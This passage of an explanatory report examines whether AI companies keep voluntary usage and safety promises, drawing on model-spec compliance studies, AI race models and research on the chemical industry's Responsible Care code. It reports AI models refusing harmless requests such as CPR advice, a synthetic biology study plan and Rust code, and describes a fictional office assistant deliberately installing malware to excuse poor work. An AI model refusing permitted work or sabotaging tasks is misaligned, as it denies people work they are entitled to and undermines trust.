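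The study covered 16 models from six developers. Its main measure used a company's own model to judge whether the company's models followed its rules, on the reasoning that they should at least pass that test. By this measure, Anthropic's models complied 82 percent of the time, OpenAI's 76 percent and Google's 64 percent. The scores were similar when the researchers averaged the verdicts of judges from all three companies, which suggests that the judges did not strongly favor their own company's models.

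The researchers chose prompts that would draw out a range of good and bad replies, so these percentages are not failure rates in everyday use. The Google result is particularly weak evidence of whether the company keeps its current promises, because the rules used for Google came from a 2022 research paper about a chatbot called Sparrow.

Some of the failures came from faults in the rules. The Model Spec told models to try to prevent imminent harm, but also to give only generic advice, with a disclaimer about their lack of expertise. The judges therefore marked models down for explaining how to perform CPR, even though that could save a life. Training a model to score better on this rule might make it less useful in an emergency.

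In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for such faults. They randomly paired values from a list of 3,307 that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, then had AI models write requests that set the two values in each pair against each other. In one request, an employee wants a paragraph assuring the board, with no caveats, that moving to the cloud will definitely halve IT costs. Helping with the task conflicts with giving the company sound advice.

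Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered more than 300,000 of these requests. A grader scored each reply from 0 to 6 on how strongly it favoured each of the two values. The researchers measured disagreement as the standard deviation of the models' scores on whichever value had the larger spread. Most of the models diverged substantially on more than 70,000 requests.

The researchers then checked five OpenAI models against the Model Spec, with three AI judges deciding by majority vote. In a random sample of 1,000 requests, all five models passed on 76 percent. In a sample of requests that had strongly divided the OpenAI models, all five passed on only 18 percent. All five failed on 5 percent of the divisive requests, compared with 1 percent of the random ones. In some of these cases, no reply could have satisfied every rule. For example, when a request for risky information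 might come from a legitimate researcher, helping breaks the safety rules and refusing breaks the rule about assuming good intentions.

The judges often disagreed as well. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48 percent of the replies as violations or unclear cases, while OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro each flagged about 36 percent. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.42, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In one disputed case, a parent asked for a home-school science curriculum that left out evolution and climate change, and the model wrote it. o3 approved the reply because it contained nothing false, while Claude flagged it for the omissions. Parts of the Model Spec therefore failed the two-strangers test of clarity, at least with these judges.

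Three of the five researchers worked at Anthropic or belonged to its fellowship programme, and they were examining a competitor's rules. They explained that the Model Spec was the only detailed public specification at the time. Their paper also reports many faults in Claude models.

Companies have since replaced the models in both studies, and OpenAI and Anthropic have published new refusal standards, so the 2025 percentages don't measure how well today's models comply. Researchers could repeat part of the exercise on newer models with OpenAI's test scenarios for the Model Spec, although OpenAI chose the questions.

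In February 2026, OpenAI revealed that ChatGPT had refused to help someone associated with Chinese law enforcement plan an online campaign to discredit the Japanese prime minister, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026). The same user had asked for edits to status reports on a wider set of covert operations. The refusal standard worked in this case, but OpenAI chose which case to publicise. Embarrassing failures tend to become public in other ways, as xAI's did when people shared sexualised images that Grok had made of real people.

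### Refusing harmless requests

A model can also break its developer's rules by refusing too much. Claude 4 Opus refused an ordinary student's request for a study plan in synthetic biology, which Zhang and colleagues blame on a filter that Anthropic had added to block dangerous biology. Several larger models refused to write code that used "unsafe" types in Rust, a programming language in which "unsafe" is a routine technical term. Smaller models treated the request as harmless, so the researchers suspect that extra safety training made the larger ones too cautious.

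Some refusals aren't clearly mistakes. All five OpenAI models declined to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. Zhang and colleagues consider this a breach of the Model Spec, which instructed models to present perspectives from across the spectrum of opinion and to write a tobacco company's business plan without moralising. But the Model Spec also called for factual accuracy, and a false medical claim could hurt someone who believed it, so OpenAI could cite its own rules to defend either writing the essay or refusing.

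Companies' models also refuse in different ways. On the requests that divided the twelve models most, o3 was the most likely to refuse outright, while Claude models more often explained themselves or suggested an alternative. This also varied by topic, with OpenAI's models especially blunt in refusing chemistry requests and Claude 4 Opus in refusing biology requests. A chemistry teacher and a biology teacher could therefore disagree about which company's model was more cautious.

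Ahmed and colleagues found a similar difference in style. OpenAI's Model Spec called for most refusals to be a single sentence without preaching, and OpenAI's models usually complied. Claude models wrote longer refusals that could seem judgmental, although they followed OpenAI's rules better overall than OpenAI's own models did.

Neither study shows how often ordinary users are wrongly refused, since both used artificial requests designed to be difficult. Zhang and colleagues also had too few truly dangerous requests about biology and chemistry, because the AI models they used to write the requests often refused to produce them.

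### What only the company can see

Outsiders can test whether a model refuses prohibited requests, and can repeat the test on a rival's model or after an update, but it is much harder for them to test how well a company monitors its users. To find out how quickly a company notices a business using its model to write fake reviews, a researcher would have to imitate one, which would break the usage policy unless the company had agreed to it. Only the company knows how long a flagged account stayed open or how many warnings a large customer received before losing access.

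Some of this information comes out in financial filings. In October 2026, Anthropic filed an S-1, which companies submit to American regulators before selling shares to the public. Customers who broke its rules accounted for an estimated 5 to 7 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of the year, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026). Anthropic told investors that tighter restrictions on these customers could slow its growth.

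The filing shows that at least some rule-breakers were paying customers, and that together they were worth a good deal of money. Anthropic's transparency page, last updated in July, contains nothing about revenue, so someone who read only the page might reasonably have imagined 11.4 million throwaway accounts, most of them free. An outsider would also want to know how long the paying customers kept paying after Anthropic first suspected them, but that information is in Anthropic's own records.

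## Why would a company keep a promise that nobody can enforce?

When only the company can see how it treats customers who break its rules, it will sometimes make more money by breaking its promises. Economists and political scientists have studied this problem for decades, mostly in older industries such as chemicals. Their theories explain why companies make promises that nobody can enforce, and when they are likely to keep them.

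### A reputation that everyone shares

Companies have reason to care about their rivals' conduct, because outsiders often can't tell one company from another. After the gas leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, investors marked down other chemical companies too, according to *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* (Lenox, 2003). Lenox calls this shared reputation a commons, because every company in the industry depends on it and none owns it. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox) reports that the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 to 14 percent between 1980 and 1990. Polls suggested that only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished between companies.

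People may judge AI in the same way. In *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024), 720 people read about an office assistant that was either a chatbot or a human. In one version of the story, the assistant deliberately downloaded malicious software to have an excuse for falling behind. People who read that a chatbot had done this thought worse of chatbot assistants in general, and those who read about a human thought worse of human assistants in much the same way. In a second experiment, with 684 people, the assistant had a name and participants rated all AIs or all humans. The AI's misdeed still lowered their opinion of AIs in general, but the human's misdeed did not lower their opinion of humans in general. The stories were fictional and concerned AI systems rather than the companies behind them, so the experiments don't show how many customers a company would lose because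 of a rival's scandal.

A shared reputation gives companies a reason to adopt a common code, but also a reason to let others pay for it. Suppose, with invented figures, that five equal AI companies could each spend 30 million dollars a year on stopping fake reviews. Each company's spending improves the public's view of AI, and that improvement is worth 10 million to each of the five. If all of them pay, each receives 50 million in benefits and comes out 20 million ahead, so all five prefer a code to no code. But a company that pays nothing while the other four pay comes out 40 million ahead, so each would most like a code that binds only the others.

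Codes exist even though, by this logic, no company should pay. One explanation is that companies differ in size. If a single company received 35 of the 50 million in benefits that its spending creates, it would pay even if nobody else did. King and Lenox therefore expected the firms most exposed to the industry's reputation to join a code first. These were large firms, firms with well-known names, and firms that made little besides chemicals. A conglomerate can survive a collapse of trust in chemicals more easily than a chemical company can.

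### Free riders, hiders and shirkers

The invented company that paid nothing while the other four paid was free riding, and real AI companies may have the same opportunity. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reports that Microsoft and Amazon attended the White House meeting in September 2026 but did not sign the accord. If the accord makes the public trust AI more, both companies will benefit without having to hire the auditors it calls for. They are therefore able to free ride, but this doesn't show that they are doing so. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Microsoft signed another pledge in November, the Paris Call, whose signatories promised to build shutdown mechanisms. Lenox calls firms that stay out of a code but behave well anyway "loners", and one has to look at what a company does to tell whether it is a loner or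 a free rider.

Adverse selection occurs when a code attracts poor performers who join to hide among good ones. An AI company with hardly any staff reviewing flagged accounts, for example, would have more to gain from signing a pledge than a careful rival, because it is more likely to need an excuse. King and Lenox compare membership to insurance because, after an accident, a member can argue that it followed the industry's accepted practice and so wasn't negligent. They also say a code could be a "smoke screen", since it makes companies look alike when their separate responses to public pressure would have revealed their differences.

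Moral hazard is the tendency of members of a voluntary code to do less than they promised because nobody can see what they do. An AI company might sign a pledge in good faith and then, in a bad quarter, halve the team that investigates suspicious accounts. The number of bans might even rise if the remaining staff closed obvious throwaway accounts and left complicated business customers alone. Screening applicants would keep out a company that never meant to comply, but catching one that stopped complying requires continued checking.

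### When breaking a rule pays

These problems all come down to whether compliance is worth its cost. In its simplest form, a company keeps a costly rule if

G < p × L + B

where G is what the company would gain by breaking the rule, p is the chance that somebody detects the breach, L is the penalty if they do, and B is the private benefit of keeping the rule, which the company gets whether or not anyone is watching. The penalty includes fines, but also lost customers, departing staff and a lower share price.

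A hypothetical AI company could earn $40 million by quietly tolerating agencies that write fake reviews. It has a 10 percent chance of being caught and gets no benefit of its own from turning the agencies away. Its expected penalty is 10 percent of the full penalty, so the full penalty would have to exceed $400 million to make turning them away more profitable.

If the chance of detection rose to 50 percent, a penalty above 80 million would be enough. The 2026 accord could help raise that chance, because its signatories have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). The auditors are to assess whether each company's internal controls work (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). But unless those controls cover how a company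 treats customers who break its usage policy, an auditor could do the job well and our company would still have a 90 percent chance of getting away with breaking its promise.

Members of a voluntary code have few ways to punish one another for breaking it. Lenox mentions New England lobster fishers who cut the buoys off the traps of anyone who overfished. Property law forbids companies from using such methods, and American antitrust law forbids them from jointly boycotting a competitor. Fines within an association may also raise antitrust concerns, and a member that dislikes its punishment can leave. The largest penalty a code can impose is therefore roughly the value of membership.

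President Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said the signatories would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). But policing is also open to free riding. A company that investigates a rival pays for the investigation and attracts ill will, while the whole industry benefits. And if the public blames AI companies in general for each scandal, a company that exposes a rival also damages its own reputation.

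Shared blame also directly reduces the company's penalty. Suppose the fake reviews came to light and cost the AI industry $1 billion in business, with our company bearing 30 percent. The company would lose $300 million, less than the $400 million needed to deter it, even though the industry's total loss would far exceed the $40 million the company earned.

The gain from breaking a promise can change even if the policy stays the same. If the fake review business grew to be worth 100 million to the company, the penalty needed to deter it would rise to a billion. A rule that a company adopted when it had few customers may therefore stop being credible as its business grows.

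A private benefit from keeping the promise lowers the penalty needed. If turning the agencies away saved the company 25 million in fraud and customer complaints, its net gain from serving them would fall from 40 million to 15 million, and a penalty above 150 million would be enough to deter it. If the benefit exceeded 40 million, the company would keep the promise without outside monitoring. OpenAI's detailed ban on using its models to train competitors is probably a rule of this kind, since enforcing it protects the company's own business. The fake review ban, by contrast, mainly protects hotels and their guests.

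The formula assumes that a company calculates like a single person, but real companies also break promises because they are disorganised. In *Green Clubs*, a review of research on voluntary environmental programmes, Potoski and Prakash (2013) point out that some firms fall short because they lack the knowledge or staff to comply. A small AI developer may fear a larger penalty and still not know how to spot a coordinated campaign.

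### The case for doing without penalties

Many sociologists and some legal scholars think economists overrate penalties. King and Lenox set out both sides and describe three ways a code might change behaviour without penalties.

One reason is shame. An association can publish the names of members that lag behind, or show a room of chief executives how their companies compare. Another is a change in norms, as the code's language enters training courses and job descriptions until employees regard compliance as part of doing their work properly. The third is know-how, because members meet and copy what has worked elsewhere. If one AI company developed a good method for linking an agency's many accounts, it could teach the others, and those that already wanted to enforce the rule would then be able to.

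All three fit the formula. Shame adds to the penalty, and makes detection more likely if competitors notice violations that the public misses. New norms raise the private benefit of complying, because managers and staff come to dislike breaking the rule in itself. Know-how makes compliance cheaper, which reduces what a company saves by cheating. The two camps therefore disagree mainly about how large these effects are when a lot of money is at stake.

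Know-how seems the most dependable of the three, but also the most limited. It helps with rules that companies already want to keep, such as stopping customers who pay with stolen cards. It does little for a rule whose only cost is the loss of good customers. Shame and norms could in principle help with those rules too, but shame still depends on somebody detecting the lapse. Only norms could restrain a company that was certain nobody would find out, and they are also the hardest of the three for an outsider to observe.

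### Benefits for members only

Club theory suggests how a company could benefit from keeping a voluntary promise. It began with the economist James Buchanan's 1965 work on goods, such as golf courses, that members share but can keep outsiders from using. Potoski and Prakash apply the idea to codes of conduct. Members of a code produce a public benefit, such as cleaner air, and in return only they may use the code's name or seal. If customers, investors and regulators treat seal holders better, membership can be worth its cost.

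A seal reserved for companies that join reduces free riding, because outsiders no longer get the reward. Losing the seal is also a penalty that is legal and easy to impose. If hospitals bought AI systems only from companies with the seal, and this trade were worth 60 million dollars a year to our invented company, losing the seal for seven years would cost it 420 million dollars, just enough to deter it from breaking its promise. By contrast, if the main reward for joining the 2026 accord is greater public trust in AI, Microsoft and Amazon receive it without signing.

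Stricter rules make a club's seal more meaningful but attract fewer members, and a seal that few companies hold may remain unknown. If the club loosens its rules until every company joins, the seal no longer helps a buyer choose between them. Van 't Veld and Kotchen model this tradeoff formally in a paper also called *Green Clubs*. They find that a government that can't control a club's size may prefer to leave the club to industry when the public benefits at stake are low. This result assumes perfect monitoring of compliance with the club's standard, which outsiders to an AI company don't have.

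Larger rewards do not always attract more members either. Coglianese and Nash studied voluntary environmental clubs run by government agencies. Some clubs offered relief from burdensome regulations, but those with the greatest regulatory benefits tended to have the fewest members. The study links this to how the agencies designed the clubs.

Strict rules achieve little if members can ignore them, so Potoski and Prakash list three "swords" against shirking: outside audits, disclosure and sanctions. They also warn that the club's sponsor may build a reputation with strict rules and later quietly dilute them. Some sponsors limit their own power to do this. The International Organization for Standardization, which publishes technical and management standards used worldwide, can change a standard only if two-thirds of the members that helped develop it and three-quarters of all voting members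 approve.

The theory also depends on somebody rewarding good conduct. Potoski and Prakash note that people say they will pay more for green products and often don't, but that organic food sells well, partly because buyers expect it to be good for their own health. An AI company's promise to keep customers' data secure likewise benefits the buyer directly. But a law firm choosing between two models gains nothing if one of them refuses to write fake reviews for dishonest marketing agencies, so a seal for such conduct would need buyers who cared about the strangers those reviews mislead.

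### Two models of an AI race

The theories so far come from industries in which companies sell much the same goods year after year. Some researchers think AI is different, because the first to build powerful AI may gain far more than everyone else. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models an extreme version in which several teams race to build powerful AI and only the first wins.

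Each team chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner then succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Capabilities are random and lie between 0 and μ, so when μ is large, capability affects who wins more than skipping precautions does. Teams also have a level of enmity, e, from 0 (they don't mind who succeeds) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster).

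Suppose none of the n teams knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team reduces its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing to an equally careful rival is worth se, so the expected gain is εse/μ. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in those cases the reduction makes a disaster more likely, for an expected loss of ε/n. The teams settle at the safety level where the gain equals the loss, s = μ/(en), or at complete safety if μ/(en) is 1 or more.

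With two bitter enemies and μ equal to 1, safety is one half, so the chance of disaster is 50 percent. With five such teams it is 80 percent. If the two enemies felt half as much enmity, they would choose complete safety. If the two bitter enemies can see each other's capabilities, the leader is only as careful as the size of its lead allows, and the average chance of disaster rises from 50 percent to two-thirds. This is a reason to be cautious about publishing how close the competitors are, but not an argument against revealing whether they keep their safety promises, which the model doesn't include.

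In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams cannot make promises, and there are no customers, courts or regulators. The model ends when one team wins, whereas a real company that refuses a lucrative contract can compete for the next one. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge several simplifications, including the assumption that all teams are equally hostile to one another. The model explains well why a close race puts pressure on safety, but its percentages are not forecasts.

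*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) adds promises to a model of a different race. Two developers work through many rounds towards a large prize. In each round, a developer either pays to work safely or works unsafely, which is free and faster. An unsafe developer may suffer a disaster and lose everything it has earned. Companies in a simulated population of 100 play this game in pairs and tend to copy the strategies that earn most.

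The result depends on how likely a disaster is. When unsafe work is one and a half times as fast as safe work, the developers as a group do best by taking the risk if the chance of disaster is below about 33 percent. Above about 78 percent, each developer prefers to work safely anyway. Between those thresholds, they would do better if all worked safely, but each is tempted to rush. According to the model, only this middle range needs governance, and punishing all unsafe work would suppress useful risk-taking when the chance of disaster is low.

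Han and colleagues therefore let developers choose whether to promise safety. If both promise and one cheats, its partner or an outside institution can punish it by slowing it down. A developer that openly declines to promise is not punished. With this choice available, unsafe work remained common where the risk was low and became rarer in the middle zone. In much of that zone, the most successful strategy was to promise safety, keep the promise if the partner had also promised, and punish a partner that cheated. But when punishing a cheat slowed the punisher just as much, some developers that promised safety and never delivered it survived in the population.

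Supporters of self-regulation could read too much into this. In the model, developers choose whether to join, but those who join and then cheat are always caught and punished. It is also unclear how one AI company could lawfully slow another down, though Han and colleagues suggest legal contracts or damage to the cheat's reputation. The model also counts only the developers' own losses, not those of, for example, a hotel ruined by fake reviews. The "low" zone, where according to the model developers should be free to take risks, could therefore include a great deal of harm to other people.

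### What evidence could settle the argument

If shame, norms and know-how are enough, members of a code without penalties should improve faster than similar firms outside it. The worst members should improve most, since they have the most to learn and face the most pressure. If penalties are necessary, members should improve no faster than outsiders, and perhaps more slowly, because membership protects them from criticism. King and Lenox tested these as opposing hypotheses on Responsible Care in the United States.

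Poor performers may join a voluntary code to hide their poor performance or to learn, so their membership alone is weak evidence of either motive. Comparing codes that expel members with codes that don't is more informative. If poor performers join for cover, a real threat of expulsion should keep many of them away. Comparing members with non-members can also mislead, because a successful code might spread good practice to firms that never joined, making its members look no better than other firms.

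The formula predicts that an AI company will keep rules more reliably when outsiders can check them. For example, it should be more careful about what its model refuses than about how quickly it drops a paying customer. The formula also predicts that rules will weaken when a rival catches up or a very large customer objects, whereas rules backed by strong norms should hold. A long record of keeping promises that cost the company little money doesn't favor either view. To tell them apart, researchers need cases where keeping the promise was expensive and breaking it would have been easy to hide, but they seldom learn about those unless an insider talks or a court orders the company to hand over its records.

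## Did codes without outside checks change behaviour in other industries?

The American chemical industry offers an unusually good test of whether companies keep promises that nobody enforces. For more than a decade, its version of Responsible Care, a voluntary code, did not require outside inspections. But federal law made members report each plant's pollution, so researchers could compare their promises with what they did.

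### Procedures without targets

The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main American trade body, adopted Responsible Care in October 1989, after the Bhopal disaster. Every member had to accept ten guiding principles and six codes, which together listed more than 100 management practices.

The codes required companies to follow procedures but did not require specific results. For example, the pollution code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but did not specify how much. As King and Lenox point out, a company could comply by redesigning a production process, phasing out a solvent, or using less paper in its offices.

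Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. The association expected continued progress but let companies move "at the pace that's right for them". One board member described the association's approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Its stated policy was to revoke the membership of any company that persistently ignored the code, but it had never done so when King and Lenox published their study in 2000.

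### Members and non-members compared

King and Lenox took their data from the US Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) Toxics Release Inventory, a public register. Manufacturing plants above a certain size must report their releases of listed chemicals to it every year. The study covered 3,606 chemical plants owned by about 1,500 companies, from 1987 to 1996. Only 130 of the companies were in Responsible Care in 1990, but they were large and owned about a third of the plants.

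King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity, because adding up pounds of pollution would have been misleading. A pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol, a common disinfectant. They then estimated how much a plant would normally emit in a given year, based on its size and type of product, and measured how far each plant's emissions were above or below that estimate.

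Members improved more slowly than non-members, although the industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period. A simple before-and-after comparison would have missed this difference and made the code look very successful. In King and Lenox's first main estimate, which adjusted for factors such as how large and well known each company was, the gap was 0.045 points a year. This was statistically significant but modest, since the standard deviation of companies' yearly changes was about 0.4 points.

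For their second main estimate, King and Lenox compared each company with itself before and after it joined or left. This removes the effect of any lasting difference between companies, such as an unusually dirty product line. Members still seemed to improve more slowly, but the difference was no longer statistically significant. Few companies had joined or left, so this method had little data. King and Lenox were therefore more confident that the code had not sped up members' improvement than that it had slowed it.

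The code may still have helped in a way that neither estimate measures. After 1990, the annual rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members but only about 2 among members. King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may have drawn the attention of campaigners and others to companies that had not joined. If so, the code reduced pollution mostly at those companies.

### The problem of self-selection

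Companies choose whether to join a code, so members and non-members may differ before the code has any effect. This self-selection can make a useful code look harmful if struggling companies join to get help, or a useless code look effective if companies join because they already plan to clean up. King and Lenox found that companies were more likely to join Responsible Care if they were larger, polluted more than similar companies, or were better known, as measured by how many business students recognised their names or brands.

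The cleanest test would assign companies to the code at random, but no trade association would allow that. To approximate this, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in their working paper *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (later revised and published), looked for something that brings a plant into the code without directly affecting how much the plant pollutes.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger give the example of Dow, which has plants in many states. If local regulators press Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining the code costs it less, because it already has to do some of what the code requires. If Dow joins, its plant in Louisiana becomes a member too, although nothing has changed there. Comparing plants like the one in Louisiana with similar plants outside the code gives a fairer estimate of the code's effect. They also used whether a company had belonged to the trade association before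 the code existed, since such companies had joined for other reasons, such as lobbying.

Economists call these outside influences instrumental variables. The method fails if the influence affects pollution in some other way, for example if Dow's engineers take what they learned in New Jersey to Louisiana. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger ran statistical checks for this and found no sign of it, but they acknowledge that no test can prove an instrument is valid.

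Their 2013 published version covers 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001, before outside certification became compulsory. They found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent relative to comparable plants. Pollution in their sample was falling by about 4 percent a year, so the increase was equal to almost four years of that decline.

The working paper was less damning. Its main estimate was that membership raised pollution per employee by about 5 percent, but the plausible range ran from a 2 percent fall to a 12 percent rise, so membership may have had no effect. Some versions of the analysis showed rises of 7 to 9 percent.

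The published study covers 543 more plants than the earlier version, uses a somewhat different list of instruments, and reports total pollution instead of pollution per employee as its headline figure. The new headline measure cannot explain most of the gap between the two estimates, because the published estimate for pollution per employee was also high, at 15.1 percent. The size of the effect therefore depends heavily on the data and the method, and the 15.9 percent figure is uncertain. But neither version found that the code had reduced pollution on average.

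Before the working paper corrected for self-selection, members appeared to pollute over 20 percent more per employee than similar non-members, so most of that difference probably came from the kind of company that joined. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger then estimated what would have happened if the 884 plants outside the code in 1999 had joined. They could say with 90 percent confidence that 377 would have polluted more per employee and only 17 less. The code did the least harm, and occasionally some good, at the dirtiest plants. That fits the idea that worse performers learn from better-run competitors, although they evidently didn't learn enough for the code to help most members.

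### Fewer accidents

Responsible Care seems to have done better at preventing accidents, even without outside inspectors. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 chemical plants over the same years, counting accidents that killed someone or put at least three people in hospital. In their main estimate, membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, a fall of 69 percent. A second method, which matched members with similar non-members, gave an estimate of only 0.66.

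The smaller estimate is easier to believe. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran report in *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* that the larger estimate was significant only at the 10 percent level, a weak standard. The larger estimate also implies that without the code, members would have had 4.3 accidents per 100 plants a year, nearly four times the rate for non-members. Still, both methods suggest that the code helped, and even the smaller estimate would mean avoided losses of about $180 million a year.

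Finger and Gamper-Rabindran argue that the same code reduced accidents but not pollution because safety was cheaper to improve and more rewarding. An explosion costs a company money in liability and insurance, and managers can prevent some accidents just by being more careful. The code encouraged this, because chief executives had to sign the annual reports and could expect pressure from their peers at regional meetings if their companies lagged behind. Cutting pollution often required expensive new equipment, and companies could legally release many of the chemicals in the register. In the formula G < p × L + B, the private benefit, B, was large for preventing accidents and small for cutting pollution.

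### The dispute over 33/50

In 1991 the EPA started a voluntary programme called 33/50. It asked companies to help cut national releases of 17 toxic chemicals by 33 percent by 1992 and by 50 percent by 1995, compared with 1988. Unlike Responsible Care, it had a numerical goal, but companies could choose their own targets and faced no penalty for missing them or dropping out. The EPA eventually invited 10,167 companies, and 1,294 joined.

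EPA's *The 33/50 Program* reports that releases and transfers of the chemicals fell by 55 percent, beating the goal. But the baseline year was three years before the programme began, so the total included cuts that companies had made before they could join. An international treaty was also phasing out two of the chemicals because they damaged the ozone layer, though these made up less than 15 percent of the 1988 releases. Companies that never joined cut their releases by 43 percent between 1990 and 1996, compared with 59 percent for those that did.

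Khanna and Damon (1999), in *EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program*, studied chemical companies and, after correcting for self-selection, found that the programme had substantially cut releases. A later summary put the cut at just under 19 percent. But Vidovic and Khanna (2007), in *Can voluntary pollution prevention programs fulfill their promises?*, studied manufacturers in 19 industry groups and concluded that the fall in emissions between 1991 and 1995 was a trend independent of the programme.

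Such trends are easy to mistake for a programme's effect. Suppose cleaner solvents become cheaper every year, so every company cuts its emissions by 10 percent a year. A researcher who looks only at how members' emissions changed after they joined will credit the programme with the entire cut. Once the researcher allows for the general decline, the apparent effect disappears.

Allowing for the trend didn't settle the matter, though. Innes and Sam (2008), in *Voluntary Pollution Reductions and the Enforcement of Environmental Law*, also accounted for year-to-year changes, in a broader sample of 319 manufacturers, and found that joining cut a company's releases by more than 45 percent of their 1990 level. This is surprisingly large, because participants in the sample reduced releases by only about 50 percent on average between 1991 and 1995. The estimate seems to imply that they would have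 done very little on their own, while non-participants cut releases by 34 percent. Participants had also been the slower group before the programme started, which gives this some support, but the estimate still depends heavily on a statistical correction and should be read with caution.

Innes and Sam also found that participants received gentler treatment from regulators, although the EPA had officially said that participation was "enforcement neutral". By 1995, joining had reduced inspections at a company's plants by 37 percent in one model, and the chance of an enforcement action by 44 percent. Companies that inspectors had visited most often before 1991 were also more likely to join, as one would expect if they hoped for such treatment.

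If Innes and Sam are right, 33/50 reduced pollution because the regulator in effect rewarded cuts with leniency, not because companies kept an unenforced promise. The regulator could do this only because it already had the power to inspect and punish. A government that doesn't inspect AI companies can't reward them with fewer inspections.

Vidovic and Khanna (2011), in *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick Effective?*, tried to remove such rewards from the comparison. Within companies that had joined, they compared plants that had made their own commitment with plants that had not. Any benefit from joining went to the whole company, so a plant gained nothing extra by committing. Across 2,034 plants, commitment had no detectable effect on emissions. However, this method would miss cuts that a company made equally at all its plants in response to the programme.

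Other research suggests that the programme at least changed how plants operated. *Inducing pollution prevention adoption* reports that participants were 38 percent more likely to adopt practices that prevent pollution. Another analysis, of about 12,000 plants, also found increased adoption during the programme. After the programme ended, recycling, recovery and treatment of waste remained more common among participants, but methods that avoid creating waste did not.

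According to a paper published by the EPA (2016), the evidence on national voluntary programmes is mixed, and researchers have tested only a few of them. A review by Darnall and Sides pooled nine earlier studies and found the results disappointing, the trade publication Environmental Protection reported in *Study* (2008). Darnall suggested that companies outside a programme may set themselves tougher goals than the programme requires. The differences between members and non-members may also be small because the threat of regulation pushes all polluters to improve, in which case comparing the two groups would hide the threat's effect.

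### Companies that report themselves

The EPA's Audit Policy also encourages companies to check their own conduct, by waiving or reducing penalties for those that find, disclose and correct their own environmental violations. In a study of 178 chemical facilities, toxic emissions from those that used the policy followed much the same trend as emissions from the others. The best predictor of a reduction was formal enforcement action.

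This evidence is weaker than it may seem, because a company can file an overdue report or get a missing permit without cutting its emissions. The policy might still improve compliance with paperwork rules, or help the regulator find problems it would have missed. But the evidence gives little reason to think that companies that look for their own violations will also reduce the underlying harm.

### From chemical plants to AI models

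As with the Canadian programme, these studies show only what a voluntary promise added to the law, because members and non-members both had to obey environmental rules. The promise did little or nothing to reduce pollution, but may have done a good deal to reduce accidents. A code might achieve more where there is no law, because companies would still have cheap improvements to make. But it would lack the inspectors and legal penalties that gave chemical companies a reason to take their promises seriously.

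AI usage policies have a gap between procedures and results similar to the one in the Responsible Care codes. A usage policy forbids customers to generate fake reviews, but it doesn't commit the company to catching any particular share of those who do. If the company only ran a filter, employed a few reviewers and published the number of accounts it had banned, nobody could accuse it of breaking its word.

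The accident findings fit the idea that shared know-how works best where companies already want to improve. By the same logic, without outside checks, AI companies are more likely to keep their promises to prevent hacked accounts than to enforce their bans on fake reviews.

The comparison is limited because a chemical plant's emissions come from the company's own equipment, while AI misuse comes from customers, who often try to evade detection. An AI company could therefore work harder every year and still see misuse rise, so poor results would be weaker evidence that it had broken its promise.

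A comparison group would also be harder to find for AI companies. King and Lenox had more than a thousand companies outside the code to compare with members. Only a few companies make the most advanced AI models, and most of them signed the 2026 accord on the same day. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger chose to study Responsible Care partly to avoid this problem. They note that in other concentrated industries, almost every firm tends to adopt a code at once, which makes the code's effect hard to identify.

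Codes for advertising and entertainment are a closer match for usage policies in one respect, because they govern content. Under a code that forbids brewers to aim advertisements at people below the drinking age, someone has to judge whether a cartoon animal appeals to children, much as someone has to judge whether a doctor has reviewed an AI diagnosis "meaningfully". But researchers can at least watch the advertisements, record when they ran and look up the age of the audience. Films are just as public, and King and Lenox mention the American film industry's independent ratings board as the kind of informed outsider that Responsible Care lacked. A customer's request to an AI model is private, so an outside board could not judge it unless the company handed it over.

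The biggest obstacle to repeating these studies for AI is the lack of data, because no public register records the misuse of AI models. Plants had to report the same chemicals to the same register every year, whether or not they had joined a code. Even in the 1990s, King and Lenox thought a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries. Companies' voluntary reports are a poor replacement for mandatory ones. Vidovic and Khanna cite research showing that companies which volunteered figures on their greenhouse gas cuts to the American government did so selectively, so the reported cuts may have been little more than publicity.

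## What did the codes that worked have in common?

The public register that showed Responsible Care's poor early record on pollution also covers the years after 2005, when the American association began requiring outside certification. Researchers could therefore study the code with and without an outside check, the closest this field has to a before-and-after test.

### Responsible Care with auditors

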